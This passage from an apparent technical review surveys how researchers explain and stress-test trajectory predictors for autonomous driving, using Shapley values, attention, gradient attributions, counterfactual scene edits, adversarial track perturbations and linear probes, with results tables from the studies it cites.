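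Removing an input is harder to define, because a neural network needs a number in every slot. Researchers can fill the slot with a fixed baseline such as zero, a value drawn at random from other recordings, or, in the conditional version, values that are typical given the remaining inputs.

Shapley values are the only attribution scores that meet a short list of reasonable requirements, and researchers often cite this as a reason to trust them. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) object that this result doesn't specify how to remove an input, and that different ways of removing one give very different scores. One of their examples is a function that squares one number and ignores another. In their data, a 5 in one position occurred only with a 5 in the other. When both were 5, the conditional version of Shapley values split the credit equally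 between them, even though the function ignored one. They found the same fault in a real model of diabetes progression, which used only three of its ten inputs, but the conditional version gave credit to all ten.

Traffic has the same kind of overlap, since the speed of one car in a queue indicates the speed of the car behind it. The conditional version could therefore assign importance to the car ahead even if the predictor used only the target's own history.

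### Neighbours that made no difference

*You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) tested the common claim that recent trajectory predictors forecast well partly because they account for interactions between agents. It used Shapley values to attribute the predictors' error, rather than their output, to their inputs.

They removed inputs in ways that suit traffic. To remove a neighbour, they cut its link to the target in the graph through which the network combines agents, as if the neighbour had never been there. To remove the target's own history, they replaced it with the track of a stationary agent. This replacement inflates the measured importance of the history. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers more than 80 metres in six seconds, so a predictor given a stationary track will make a large error, and the method counts the increase in error as the history's contribution.

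The study tested three published networks, Social-STGCNN, Trajectron++ and PECNet, and a new variant called Trajectron++Edge. The original Trajectron++ merges all neighbours of one type into a single node. The variant has a separate link for each neighbour, so two pedestrians can affect the target differently.

Three of the datasets were common benchmarks: ETH-UCY, nuScenes and the Stanford Drone Dataset (SDD), which has over 11,000 pedestrians, cyclists, cars and other agents on a university campus. The fourth, SportVU, tracks the ten players and the ball in professional basketball games, where Makansi and colleagues expected interaction to matter much more.

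Neighbours differ from scene to scene, so an average for "neighbour number three" would be meaningless. The researchers instead took the highest Shapley value among the neighbours in each scene and averaged these maxima over the dataset:

$$\phi_{\text{social}}=\mathbb E\Bigl[\max_{j}\phi_j\Bigr].$$

Makansi and colleagues call this the social interaction score. Because it is the maximum of several noisy values, it tends to be above zero even if none of the neighbours matters. For comparison, they add a random agent, taken from another scene or moment, and compute its contribution too.

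On all three benchmarks, the target's history contributed by far the most. The social interaction score was close to zero, and the random agent scored almost the same as the real neighbours. Removing every neighbour at once supported the same conclusion. The table gives the minFDE with and without neighbours, in each dataset's own units.

| Dataset | Trajectron++, with neighbours | Without | Trajectron++Edge, with neighbours | Without |
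|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH-UCY | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| SDD | 2.05 | 2.07 | 2.14 | 2.16 |
| nuScenes | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| SportVU | 5.31 | 8.98 | 5.22 | 11.18 |

In the nuScenes row, the variant with separate links had a much smaller error than the original, but it kept nearly all of this advantage when the researchers removed the neighbours. The improvement probably came from the deeper network they had also given the variant for the target's history, rather than from better modelling of interaction.

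On basketball data, the same networks did depend on neighbours. Removing the other players and the ball raised the variant's minFDE from 5.22 to 11.18, and real players had clearly higher contribution scores than random ones. In one counter-attack, three players and the ball contributed more to the forecast's accuracy than the target player's own history. PECNet depended less on the other players. Without them, its minADE rose from 7.95 to 9.78, but its minFDE did not change.

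### What a score near zero can mean

Makansi and colleagues note that the near-zero scores could mean either that neighbours had little influence on the agents in those recordings or that the network failed to learn their influence. A score of zero is evidence of a fault in the model only when a researcher already knows that an influence exists.

Some independent evidence supports the first possibility for ETH-UCY, where Schöller and colleagues' small network did no better even when given the neighbours' true future positions. The question is more open for nuScenes, because cars follow and yield to one another.

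A positive score doesn't prove influence either. The researchers compare their method with Granger causality, a concept from economics that treats one series of measurements as influencing another if its past improves forecasts of the other. The inference requires that no effect is instantaneous, no unobserved cause affects both series, and the forecasts make the best possible use of the data. Traffic easily violates the second condition. If two cars brake for a light that is missing from the input, the motion of the car ahead will help forecast that of the car behind, even if the driver behind never looked at the car ahead.

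Some statisticians argue that researchers should measure the strength of a feature's influence by replacing it with a random one rather than deleting it. Makansi and colleagues tried this on the basketball data by substituting players from other games, and reached the same conclusions.

"You Mostly Walk Alone" reports that the target's past trajectory was the only feature the models used on the standard benchmarks, but its experiment compared that history only with the target's neighbours. The more serious gap is that the experiment did not score map features such as lanes, crosswalks or signals.

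### How much the road contributes

*Towards explainable motion prediction using heterogeneous graph representations* (Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues, 2023) presents XHGP, a predictor that represents a scene as a graph of lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. To test how much XHGP uses the road and other agents, the researchers hid part of the lanes, or part of the other agents' tracks, in nuScenes data and measured the minADE of the five most probable paths, in metres.

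| Share of the input left | Lanes hidden | Other agents hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 95% | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| 90% | 1.44 | 1.31 |
| 50% | 2.11 | 1.34 |
| 0% | 2.72 | 1.38 |

Removing a tenth of the lanes harmed the predictions more than removing all other road users. XHGP generates each path by following a route through the lane graph, so it was bound to be sensitive to lanes, and another design might be less so. The test also removed inputs from an otherwise complete scene, so it would miss the contribution of any information that lanes and other road users both provide. Still, the gap is large, and the small effect of other road users agrees with the findings of Makansi and colleagues. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues suggest that other road users mattered so little because a driver's own past motion and the road are enough to forecast most trajectories, and because nuScenes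 contains too few scenes in which interaction determines what happens.

An importance score for an agent's whole history does not show which past positions the predictor uses. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) tested several networks with shorter and shorter histories, because a pedestrian who first appears close to the car has no long track. Two networks predicted no better from all eight past positions than from the latest four, and a third, Muse-VAE, seemed to rely almost entirely on the latest two and the map. A high score for history may therefore mean little more than that the model uses the agent's current velocity. PECNet, however, kept improving as its history grew longer.

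### Newer predictors and larger datasets

Recent predictors do use neighbours on driving data, which was still in question in 2022. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) computed a Shapley value for every neighbour in five newer networks, two on nuScenes and three on Waymo Open Motion. Removing all the neighbours increased the error in all five.

They attributed negative log-likelihood to neighbours, calling those whose presence improved it "Super Agents" and those whose presence worsened it "Confounding Agents". The table shows minADE in metres with all neighbours, with only the Super Agents and with none. The nuScenes figures are for ten forecast paths. The last model, BeTop, forecasts pairs of agents jointly, and for it they kept the pair and removed everyone else.

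| Model and dataset | All neighbours | Helpful only | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet, nuScenes | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 |
| LAformer, nuScenes | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 |
| MotionTransformer, Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA, Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop, Waymo pairs | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

On Waymo's data, neighbours reduced the error by about a fifth. MotionTransformer's minFDE fell by a quarter, from 1.919 to 1.440 metres. The Waymo scenes were selected for interaction, which probably explains part of the contrast with Makansi and colleagues' results. It can't explain all of it, because neighbours also helped on nuScenes, where they reduced LAformer's minADE for five paths from 1.913 to 1.604 metres.

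Makansi and colleagues' finding no longer holds for trajectory predictors in general, although it may well be right about the networks they tested. The newer figures may overstate how much predictors use neighbours. All five networks were trained on scenes with neighbours, so some of the added error may come from the unfamiliarity of an empty street rather than from the loss of useful information. A network trained without neighbours would provide a fairer comparison.

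Jost and colleagues argue that the effects of helpful and harmful neighbours nearly cancel out. This is reasonably accurate for QEANet, whose error fell by 0.155 metres with only the helpful neighbours present and by 0.063 metres with all neighbours present. It is not accurate for the two Waymo models that forecast one agent at a time, where harmful neighbours raised minADE by about half a centimetre, compared with a total improvement of 17 to 19 centimetres.

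The middle column also reflects a selection effect, because Jost and colleagues picked the helpful neighbours by checking each one against the recorded future. Even if neighbours changed a forecast at random, some would improve it by luck, and keeping only those would reduce the error. The researchers acknowledge that this sorting needs the recorded future, so a car could not do it while driving.

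Cancellation between neighbours' effects doesn't explain the earlier result either, because the social interaction score counts only the most helpful neighbour in each scene. One strongly helpful neighbour would have raised the score regardless of the others.

The more troubling result is that retraining a model can change which neighbours help it. Jost and colleagues trained QEANet five times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. They then counted how many of the five versions each neighbour helped. If each outcome were a coin toss, all five versions would agree on about one neighbour in sixteen. The measured agreement was close to what chance would produce. When they instead ran one trained network five times, the results were largely consistent, so the disagreement came from training and not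 from noise in the attribution.

The five networks had the same design and training data but used the same neighbours differently, which illustrates how networks can fit the same recordings while relying on different information. An engineer who finds that a neighbour improved one trained network's forecast should therefore not expect the same to hold for the next version.

Human judgement didn't separate helpful neighbours from harmful ones very well either. Jost and colleagues compared MotionTransformer's scores with human labels of which agents influenced a driver. The labelled agents were only slightly more likely than chance to improve the forecast, and the unlabelled ones matched the random baseline. They then added a filter that limits how much information about neighbours passes through the network. MotionTransformer's minADE on the full validation set improved slightly, from 0.673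 to 0.664 metres, but the five versions agreed no better than before.

### Explanations from gradients

Shapley values require many runs of the network for each scene. Gradients take less computation. The gradient of an output with respect to an input measures how much the output would change if the input changed by a tiny amount, and software for training networks computes it for all inputs at once.

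A plain gradient can miss an important input. Suppose a predictor's probability that a car will stop rises by 0.4 for every 1 m/s² of braking by the car ahead, up to 2 m/s², and then stays at 0.8. If the car ahead brakes at 4 m/s², slightly harder or softer braking doesn't change the probability, so the gradient is zero even though braking accounts for the entire 0.8.

Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

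$$IG_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, the baseline is no braking. The gradient is 0.4 on the first half of the line and zero on the second, so the integral is 0.2 and the attribution is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the method as an extension of the Shapley value to continuous inputs.

*SCOUT* (Carrasco, Fernández Llorca and Sotelo, 2021) applied integrated gradients to a predictor that represents road users as a graph, and compared the results with the network's attention. In the four scenes chosen as illustrations, the nearest road users mattered most to the prediction. These examples show that the method can produce plausible explanations, but four scenes are not enough to measure how often the explanations are correct.

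The choice of baseline matters because many predictors place the target agent at the origin of the coordinate system, so setting a neighbour's position to zero puts it on top of the target. The points between the neighbour's real position and this baseline move it steadily closer to the target until the two overlap. The gradients along that line therefore measure the network's sensitivity in unrealistic scenes.

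### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights are the easiest explanation to obtain, because a transformer already computes them. A researcher can draw a thick line from a car to each neighbour with a large weight and present the drawing as an explanation of the forecast.

Researchers in language processing have argued since 2019 over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient measures of importance, and that very different weights could yield equivalent predictions. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. They showed that the alternative weights performed poorly in a simple diagnostic test, so their existence did not prove the original ones meaningless.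 *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone who wants faithful scores for the inputs should use attention when other methods exist for that purpose.

These papers studied text, and mostly older kinds of network, but trajectory prediction has the same problem. An attention weight $a_{ij}$ multiplies a vector $Vz_j$, and the size of the product depends on both. A neighbour with a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.1 adds 0.06 to the target's vector. A neighbour with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 3 adds 0.3, five times as much, but is drawn with a thinner line. After the first layer, each neighbour's vector also contains information about other parts of the scene.

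Carrasco Limeros and colleagues accept that attention is only a proxy for an explanation, and they are among the few who have tested it on a trajectory predictor. They compared XHGP's attention with GNNExplainer, which searches for the smallest part of a graph that preserves the model's forecast. For each method, they counted how often the forecast moved by at least 2 metres when they deleted the elements marked as important, and again when they kept only those elements. If an explanation is good, the forecast should move often in the first test and rarely in the second.

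| Method | Forecast changed after deleting the important elements | Forecast changed after keeping only those elements | Share of elements not marked important |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 47% | 97% | 81% |
| Attention | 57% | 96% | 64% |

Attention did a little better on deletion, but it also marked about twice as many elements, so there was more to delete. When the predictor had only the elements that an explanation marked as important (middle column), its forecast nearly always changed. Either the remaining elements also mattered, or the network handles such stripped-down scenes badly. In both cases, the drawings don't fully explain the predictor's forecasts.

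In the same study, XHGP gave large weights to some parked vehicles and to pedestrians on the pavement who played no part in the manoeuvre. The researchers suggest that these agents marked the edge of the road, because the graph described lanes only by their centrelines. XHGP may really have used these agents, but a reader of the attention map would naturally and wrongly assume that it was allowing for a pedestrian who might step out.

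Attention can seem to contradict attribution. *Recall to Predict* (Vivekanandan, Abouelazm and Zöllner, 2026) describes a predictor, trained on Argoverse 2 and Waymo data, that selects candidate paths from a bank of 4,096 stored ones and then refines them. In the selection stage, about 42 per cent of the attention went to neighbours and less than 8 per cent to the target's own history, nearly all of that to the last four time steps. The remaining half went to an empty slot that lets the network attend to none of the inputs. The researchers conclude that the model relies more on social context than on the target's past.

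That would reverse the ranking that Makansi and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Attention weights show how the network mixes its vectors at one stage, while Shapley values show how much worse the forecast gets without an input. This model also scales each source's contribution before adding it, and its later refinement stage uses the target's history again. A few recent positions could therefore receive 8 per cent of the attention and still determine most of the predicted path.

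Attention may be more useful as a warning that a forecast may be wrong. *TPK* (2025) compared a predictor's attention to neighbours with a separate score of how important each interaction should be, and found that forecasts tended to be wrong where the two differed most. This correlation did not appear when the score simply fell with distance. The paper proposes monitoring the difference while the car drives, which would not require a record of what happened next. Other researchers try to control attention directly. For example, *Curb Your Attention* (2024) estimates which agents influence the target and steers the network's attention towards them.

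In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the warning-sign idea with attribution instead of attention. They studied three end-to-end models that plan the ego vehicle's path from six cameras. For each planned path, they searched for the image regions that were enough on their own to reproduce the path and whose removal changed it most. They then measured how concentrated these regions were within and across the cameras, on the theory that a plan is fragile if it depends on a small patch of one image.

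The measures had a rank correlation of about 0.30 with the error of the planned path. Given one plan that overlapped a recorded object, which counted as a collision, and one that didn't, the combined measures ranked the colliding plan as riskier about 77 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Scores based only on the number and arrangement of visible objects did so 55 to 64 per cent of the time, so crowded scenes don't fully explain the result. The test was open loop and covered planners rather than forecasts of other agents. The measures also don't identify what went wrong in any particular plan.

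## Changing the scene to test the predictor

An engineer who suspects that a forecast depends on a parked car can delete the car from the recorded scene and run the predictor again. If the forecast moves by three metres, it depended on the parked car in that scene. Researchers call the edited scene a counterfactual because it describes a situation that did not happen.

Attribution scores also come from removing inputs, but they don't show how much an input should matter. An edit is most useful when a person can predict what a competent driver would do. A driver going straight on would ignore a car parked on the far side of the junction, so deleting it should barely change the forecast. The driver would stop for a pedestrian on the crosswalk, so adding one should change the forecast from "go" to "stop". A predictor can fail by reacting to something irrelevant or by ignoring something important.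 An edit also specifies the alternative that a "why?" question often leaves out, such as a green light instead of a red one.

### Deleting agents that drivers ignored

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, tested whether predictors react when irrelevant road users are deleted from a scene. They first asked people to watch 20-second scenes from Waymo's validation data and mark every agent "whose presence would modify or influence human driver behavior in any way". Five people labelled each scene, and an agent counted as causal if even one of them marked it, because deleting an agent that mattered would spoil the test. Even so, only 13 per cent of agents counted as causal. They were on average 28 metres from Waymo's vehicle, compared with 49 metres for all agents.

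The labellers saw the scene from Waymo's vehicle, so they could judge influence only on that vehicle. The models therefore forecast the path of Waymo's own vehicle, as if it were any other road user. The researchers deleted every non-causal agent, ran the models again and scored the original and new forecasts against the recorded path.

| Model | minADE, original scene | minADE, irrelevant agents deleted | Average change per scene | Change as share of original |
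|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 0.395 m | 0.141 m | 37.5% |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 m | 0.265 m | 0.067 m | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 0.406 m | 0.101 m | 25.7% |

The average error hardly rose, because in 43 per cent of scenes the deletion made the forecast better. If the error rises from 0.3 to 0.5 metres in one scene and falls from 0.5 to 0.3 in another, the average stays the same although both forecasts moved. Roelofs and colleagues therefore averaged the size of the change and ignored its direction. With $m_i$ as the minADE in scene $i$ and $m_i'$ as its value after the deletion,

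$$\text{Abs}(\Delta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert m_i'-m_i\rvert .$$

Most scenes changed by 0.1 metres or less. A small share changed by more than a metre, and a few by as much as 8 metres.

Deleting the causal agents changed the error by 0.145 metres, averaged over six versions of the models, and deleting the non-causal ones changed it by 0.131. The two figures are close partly because most scenes have far more non-causal agents to delete. When the researchers deleted equal numbers of each, the change for non-causal agents fell to 0.051 metres. The models were therefore somewhat more sensitive to causal agents, but a network that gave more weight to nearby agents would have produced a similar gap.

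Low sensitivity isn't always a good sign either. On a measure that directly compares forecasts from before and after agents are removed, Wayformer's predicted paths changed less than the other models' when the missing agents were irrelevant, but also when they were causal.

### From a dependence to a reason

Some of the worst forecasts in the study predicted a right turn in the middle of a straight road after the other agents were removed. Another predicted slowing down, although the road was emptier. These forecasts clearly depended on agents that a driver would have ignored, but removing the agents doesn't show how.

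Roelofs and colleagues suggest four possible explanations for the models' sensitivity to the deletions. The models may work out where the road is from the positions of other vehicles instead of from the map, much as XHGP seemed to use parked cars as markers of the road's edge. They may have memorised chance patterns, such as the number of cars in a distant car park. Nearly empty scenes may be rare in the training data. Finally, the deletion may change which manoeuvres the limited number of modes covers. When the researchers deliberately trained a MultiPath++ model for too long, it became more sensitive to the deletions, which is some evidence for the second explanation. Each explanation would call for a different fix, and an engineer would need further edits to the scene to tell them apart. For example, deleting only the moving traffic would show whether the parked cars alone keep the forecast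 on the road.

The result also applies only to the scene the engineer edited, as the contrast between the typical scene and the 8-metre failures shows. It may not even hold after retraining, since Jost and colleagues found that the same neighbour helped one trained copy of a network and harmed another. An unchanged forecast also doesn't prove that the predictor ignores the deleted input, because another input may carry the same information.

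Another difficulty is that the recorded path may no longer be the right answer after an edit. Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, define the causal effect of removing a set of agents $R$ as

$$\mathcal E_R=\lVert y-y_R\rVert ,$$

where $y$ is the path that the road user took and $y_R$ is the path they would have taken without those agents. Nobody can record $y_R$. The Causal Agents benchmark assumes that it equals $y$ whenever the labellers marked every agent in $R$ as irrelevant.

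Rahimi and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. Labellers looked for direct influence and were not expected to follow chains of cause and effect. If a vehicle is behind a queue of five cars, only the nearest counts as causal, even though the first car's braking would eventually affect the vehicle too. The labellers also judged agents one at a time, whereas the test deletes them all together. If two pedestrians block a car's way, removing either alone may make no difference, but the car would drive on if both were gone.

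To see both futures, the researchers simulated pedestrians who follow fixed rules for avoiding one another. A simulated person often changed course when the researchers removed more than two supposedly irrelevant neighbours together. Some of the sensitivity in the Causal Agents results may therefore be a correct response to a real change in the scene. In this simulator, most recent models coped fairly well with the removal of irrelevant agents but had trouble with indirect influence. The simulated people walked in an open area, so the size of the problem on roads is uncertain.

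### Bending the road

Forecasts are easier to judge when the edit changes the road, because a forecast for a car in normal traffic should stay on the road whatever the road's shape. In *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021) took scenes from the Argoverse dataset and bent the road ahead of the car into a single turn, a double turn or a series of ripples. They tried several bends in each scene and kept the one that sent the most forecast points off the road.

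| Model | Scenes with an off-road forecast, original | Same, after the edit | Share of forecast points off the road, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2% | 82% | 43% |
| WIMP | 1% | 63% | 22% |
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% | 23% |
| Rule-based lane follower | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 66 per cent for LaneGCN is the share of scenes in which at least one bend caused an off-road forecast, not the share of bends that did. The rate depended heavily on how sharp the bends were, and was 8 per cent at the gentlest setting. Left turns caused more failures than right turns, which the researchers think may come from an imbalance in the data.

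Bahari and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to extend the car's past path and largely ignored the road. In most training scenes, the past path indicates where the car will go. A driver approaching a bend, for example, has usually begun to slow down or steer before the forecast starts. In the edited scenes, the past path gives almost no hint of the bend, so a model needs the map to predict it.

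This need not conflict with XHGP's heavy dependence on lanes, because XHGP's design forces it to use the map and the two tests measure different things. Hiding the map measures how much it contributes in recorded scenes, where it mostly agrees with the car's past motion, while bending it measures what the network does when the map and past motion disagree.

After further training on a mixture of original and edited scenes, LaneGCN's rate of off-road forecasts fell from 66 to 46 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on the original scenes. The edits thus identified a real gap in the training data, although the further training left most of the off-road forecasts uncorrected.

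### Moving an agent's past by centimetres

Small changes to an agent's recorded positions test whether a predictor can tolerate the position errors that every real tracker makes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for the small changes that would increase prediction error the most. They tested three predictors on three driving datasets and moved no position by more than a metre, which keeps a normally driven car in its lane. The average displacement error rose by 167 per cent and the final displacement error by 150 per cent. In 62 per cent of cases the forecast moved sideways, forwards or backwards by more than 1.85 metres, half the width of a lane.

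When the researchers reduced the limit to 20 centimetres on one dataset, the average error still rose by 86 per cent, and 27 per cent of the deviations exceeded half a lane. Removing half or all of the surrounding traffic did not change the worst-case error, which suggests that these models' forecasts depended mainly on the target's own track. A version of Trajectron++ that received a map had a 31 per cent lower error on the altered tracks than the version without one. Zhang and colleagues think the map reduces the weight the network gives the altered positions. In one of their cases, the altered track made a car driving straight look as if it was changing lanes, which made the planner brake hard.

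Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021), in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, similarly altered pedestrian tracks and counted how often a forecast had two people collide, which rarely happens in reality. Across six predictors, the collision rate was 7 to 16 per cent on the original tracks and 59 to 90 per cent after changes that averaged 3 to 11 centimetres. A model with an explicit rule that people avoid each other had a collision rate of at most 1.3 per cent on the same altered tracks, although earlier work had found it less accurate overall.

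Random errors did far less harm than worst-case changes. For one predictor, random noise of about 20 centimetres raised the collision rate from 7.3 to 17.6 per cent, while worst-case changes of only 4 centimetres raised it to 88 per cent. The worst-case figures are therefore not the failure rates to expect from ordinary tracking errors.

Some sensitivity is unavoidable, because any model that infers speed from recent positions will magnify errors in them. Even the constant-velocity rule, which is transparent, multiplies a small error in the last position many times over. The last observed position also had the greatest influence on the networks in Saadatnejad and colleagues' study, so part of the sensitivity they found is this ordinary magnification. The collisions are harder to explain this way, because a network that had learned how people avoid one another would have steered its forecasts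 apart even from slightly wrong starting positions. In the study, neighbours' forecasts did move out of the way, but not far enough.

Training on altered tracks reduces the errors they cause, but usually makes predictions on ordinary scenes somewhat worse. Zhang and colleagues cut the error on altered tracks by 26 per cent by combining added noise with smoothing, while the error on normal tracks rose by 11 per cent. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, used a more elaborate training method that improved performance on altered tracks by 46 per cent and worsened it on normal ones by 3 per cent.

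### Whether edited scenes resemble real traffic

A bad forecast may be harmless if the edited scene could never occur. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) raises this objection to tests that search for changes that worsen the forecast, because the errors may come from implausible motion rather than a weakness in the model.

Researchers have tried to answer it by ruling out impossible scenes. Bahari and colleagues limited the car's speed to what tyre friction allows on the bend,

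$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{\mu g R},$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, which they set at 0.7, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $R$ is the radius of the tightest curve. On a bend with a radius of 20 metres, the limit is 11.7 metres per second, or about 42 km/h. They slowed the car's past motion whenever it exceeded the limit. The rule-based lane follower obeyed a model of a car's motion and stayed on the road throughout, so the edited roads were drivable. For altered tracks, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, used a model of vehicle dynamics to ensure that a real car could follow them. Prediction error still rose by more than 50 per cent.

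A drivable scene may still be very rare. Zhang and colleagues found that their altered tracks changed acceleration unusually often. A simple detector based on this caught 88 per cent of them but also flagged 27 per cent of normal tracks, so a fair share of real driving resembles the altered tracks in this respect.

Bahari and colleagues also searched public maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for places that resembled their edited roads. They found real streets where the predicted trajectories left the road too. They give only examples and no failure rate, so the search shows that such roads exist but not how often a car would encounter one.

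Navarro and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the road as it was recorded. They sorted about 45,000 Waymo scenes by road layout, trained four predictors on most of them and tested the predictors on layouts held back from training. The held-back roads were mostly long, straight corridors, simpler than those in the training data, yet minADE was 10 to 26 per cent higher than on familiar layouts. A small network given only the vehicle's own past motion did about equally well on both, so the difference probably comes from how the larger models use the map. This supports Bahari and colleagues' conclusion that predictors transfer poorly to unfamiliar roads, although the effect is much smaller than with their worst-case bends.

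Deleting agents can also make a scene unrealistic. A city street with 87 per cent of its road users removed may be unlike anything in the training data. That would explain why removing only a few irrelevant agents has a smaller effect, and why training on thinned-out scenes helps. When Roelofs and colleagues randomly dropped stationary agents while training a MultiPath++ model that forecast all agents, its average change after deletion fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres, and its error on untouched scenes fell from 0.900 to 0.819 metres.

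Two later works edit scenes more carefully. *STEP* (2025), a platform for comparing predictors, limits how much an edit may change both the agent's past and its future, so that the recorded future remains a reasonable answer. *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025) replaces an agent's past with a short, whole manoeuvre from the dataset, such as a left turn or a lane change, to measure how interactive a scene is.

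### Newer predictors

Predictors were still sensitive to irrelevant agents in 2026. Navarro and colleagues used the Causal Agents labels to remove the irrelevant agents from the most crowded 15 per cent of their scenes, which they had kept out of training. The minADE of AutoBot, SceneTransformer, Wayformer and MotionTransformer was 23 to 35 per cent higher on these scenes than on ordinary ones.

Part of that increase did not come from the deletion. The network that received only the vehicle's own motion also had a 6 per cent higher minADE, presumably because crowded scenes are harder to forecast. Crowding may also explain some of the remaining gap by affecting how the larger models process the map, since the study did not test the same scenes with their irrelevant agents left in. The four designs date from 2021 and 2022, and the researchers trained each model once per test, so small differences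 between them mean little. Jost and colleagues used the same labels on MotionTransformer and the newer EDA, and found that their filter on information about neighbours made forecasts more stable.

Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*, tested more recent networks, five transformers trained on Argoverse 2, including DeMo++, which ranked eighth on the benchmark's leaderboard. They added random errors to the agents' histories instead of searching for the worst ones. One kind imitates errors from the car's own sensors and grows with distance, to about 10 centimetres for an agent 100 metres away, with matching errors in speed and heading. The other imitates errors in the positions that other vehicles report by radio, which arise when those vehicles misjudge their own location.

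| Errors added to the past tracks | DeMo++ minADE, six paths | DeMo++ minADE, most confident path only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 m | 1.50 m |
| Sensor noise | 0.86 m | 1.77 m |
| Sensor noise and 0.5 m radio-report noise | 1.33 m | 2.64 m |
| Sensor noise and 2 m radio-report noise | 2.46 m | 4.79 m |

Salehi and colleagues call the models relatively robust to sensor noise, but sensor errors of a few centimetres raised the best-of-six prediction error by two-fifths, which is not small. With the strongest radio-report noise, the error of the worst-affected model rose to about six times its original value. The simulation does not correlate successive errors, whereas real positioning errors often persist for seconds. A steadily offset track is easier to extend than a jagged one, so the largest increases may overstate the problem on the road.

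The researchers also retrained DeMo++ and Forecast-MAE, the most sensitive of the five models, on tracks with added noise, changing nothing else about them. The errors then stayed within about 1.2 times their noise-free values for noise of up to 2 metres, and within about 1.5 times for 5 metres, which was more noise than in their training data. Smoothing the tracks before feeding them to the original models helped much less. Most of the sensitivity therefore came from training on unrealistically clean tracks rather than from the design of the networks, a conclusion that editing a single scene could not have established.

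These tests can find failures only among the edits that someone tries. Certification aims to prove a limit on how far the forecast can move under any change within a given radius. *TrajRS* (2026) defines such guarantees for pedestrian forecasts, where each past position can move anywhere within a circle of fixed size.

Models that work directly from camera images have no list of agents to delete from, so researchers edit the images instead. *SparseWAM* (2026) describes a test set with 400 pairs of original and edited images for each of four changes: removing the vehicle ahead, inserting a pedestrian, turning day into night and adding heavy rain. Two people checked that every edited image looked real and kept the same road, viewpoint and other agents. Even when the edit is perfect, researchers have to judge how the plan should change, if at all. A plan that changes when rain is added may be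 correct, because a careful driver slows down in heavy rain.

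## Reading a predictor's internal features

Deleting a parked car from a scene can show that a forecast depended on the car, but not how the network used it. To learn that, researchers try to work out which numbers in the latent representation stand for a speed, a lane or a left turn. Many of their methods come from research on language models.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads one property of the scene from the network's internal numbers. Suppose $h$ is the vector for a car and the possible answers are "slow", "moderate" and "fast". The probe computes a score for each answer,

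$$s=Wh+b,$$

and picks the answer with the highest score. Researchers fit $W$ and $b$ to examples and leave the network itself unchanged. They keep the probe this simple because a more powerful classifier could work out the speed by itself from positions stored in $h$. If a linear probe succeeds, the speed is already there in an easily readable form.

In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner trained probes on the motion-processing parts of the predictors Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR. They used fixed rules to sort tracks into classes.

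| Property | Classes |
|---|---|
| Speed | Low (under 25 km/h), moderate, high (over 50 km/h), backwards |
| Acceleration | Accelerating, constant, decelerating |
| Direction | Left, straight, right, stationary |
| Agent type | For example, pedestrian or vehicle |

On Argoverse 2, the probes were about equally accurate for all three predictors. When the researchers compared RedMotion models trained on the two datasets with tracks of the same length, the speed probe was right 94.5 per cent of the time on Waymo's data and 75.3 per cent on Argoverse 2. Low speeds make up 62 per cent of the Waymo tracks and 53 per cent of the Argoverse 2 tracks, so a probe that always predicted "low" would be right that often.

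A few lines of code can compute all of these properties except agent type from a track, which is the network's input. A successful probe may therefore have found little that wasn't already easy to read from the input. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* by training a second probe on the raw input and reporting the difference between the two probes' results. They studied SMART, a trajectory predictor, and two driving policies, which are networks that directly output the ego vehicle's actions. One policy had learned by imitating recorded drivers and the other by earning rewards in a simulator. Each probe predicted which cell of an 8-by-8 grid a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later.

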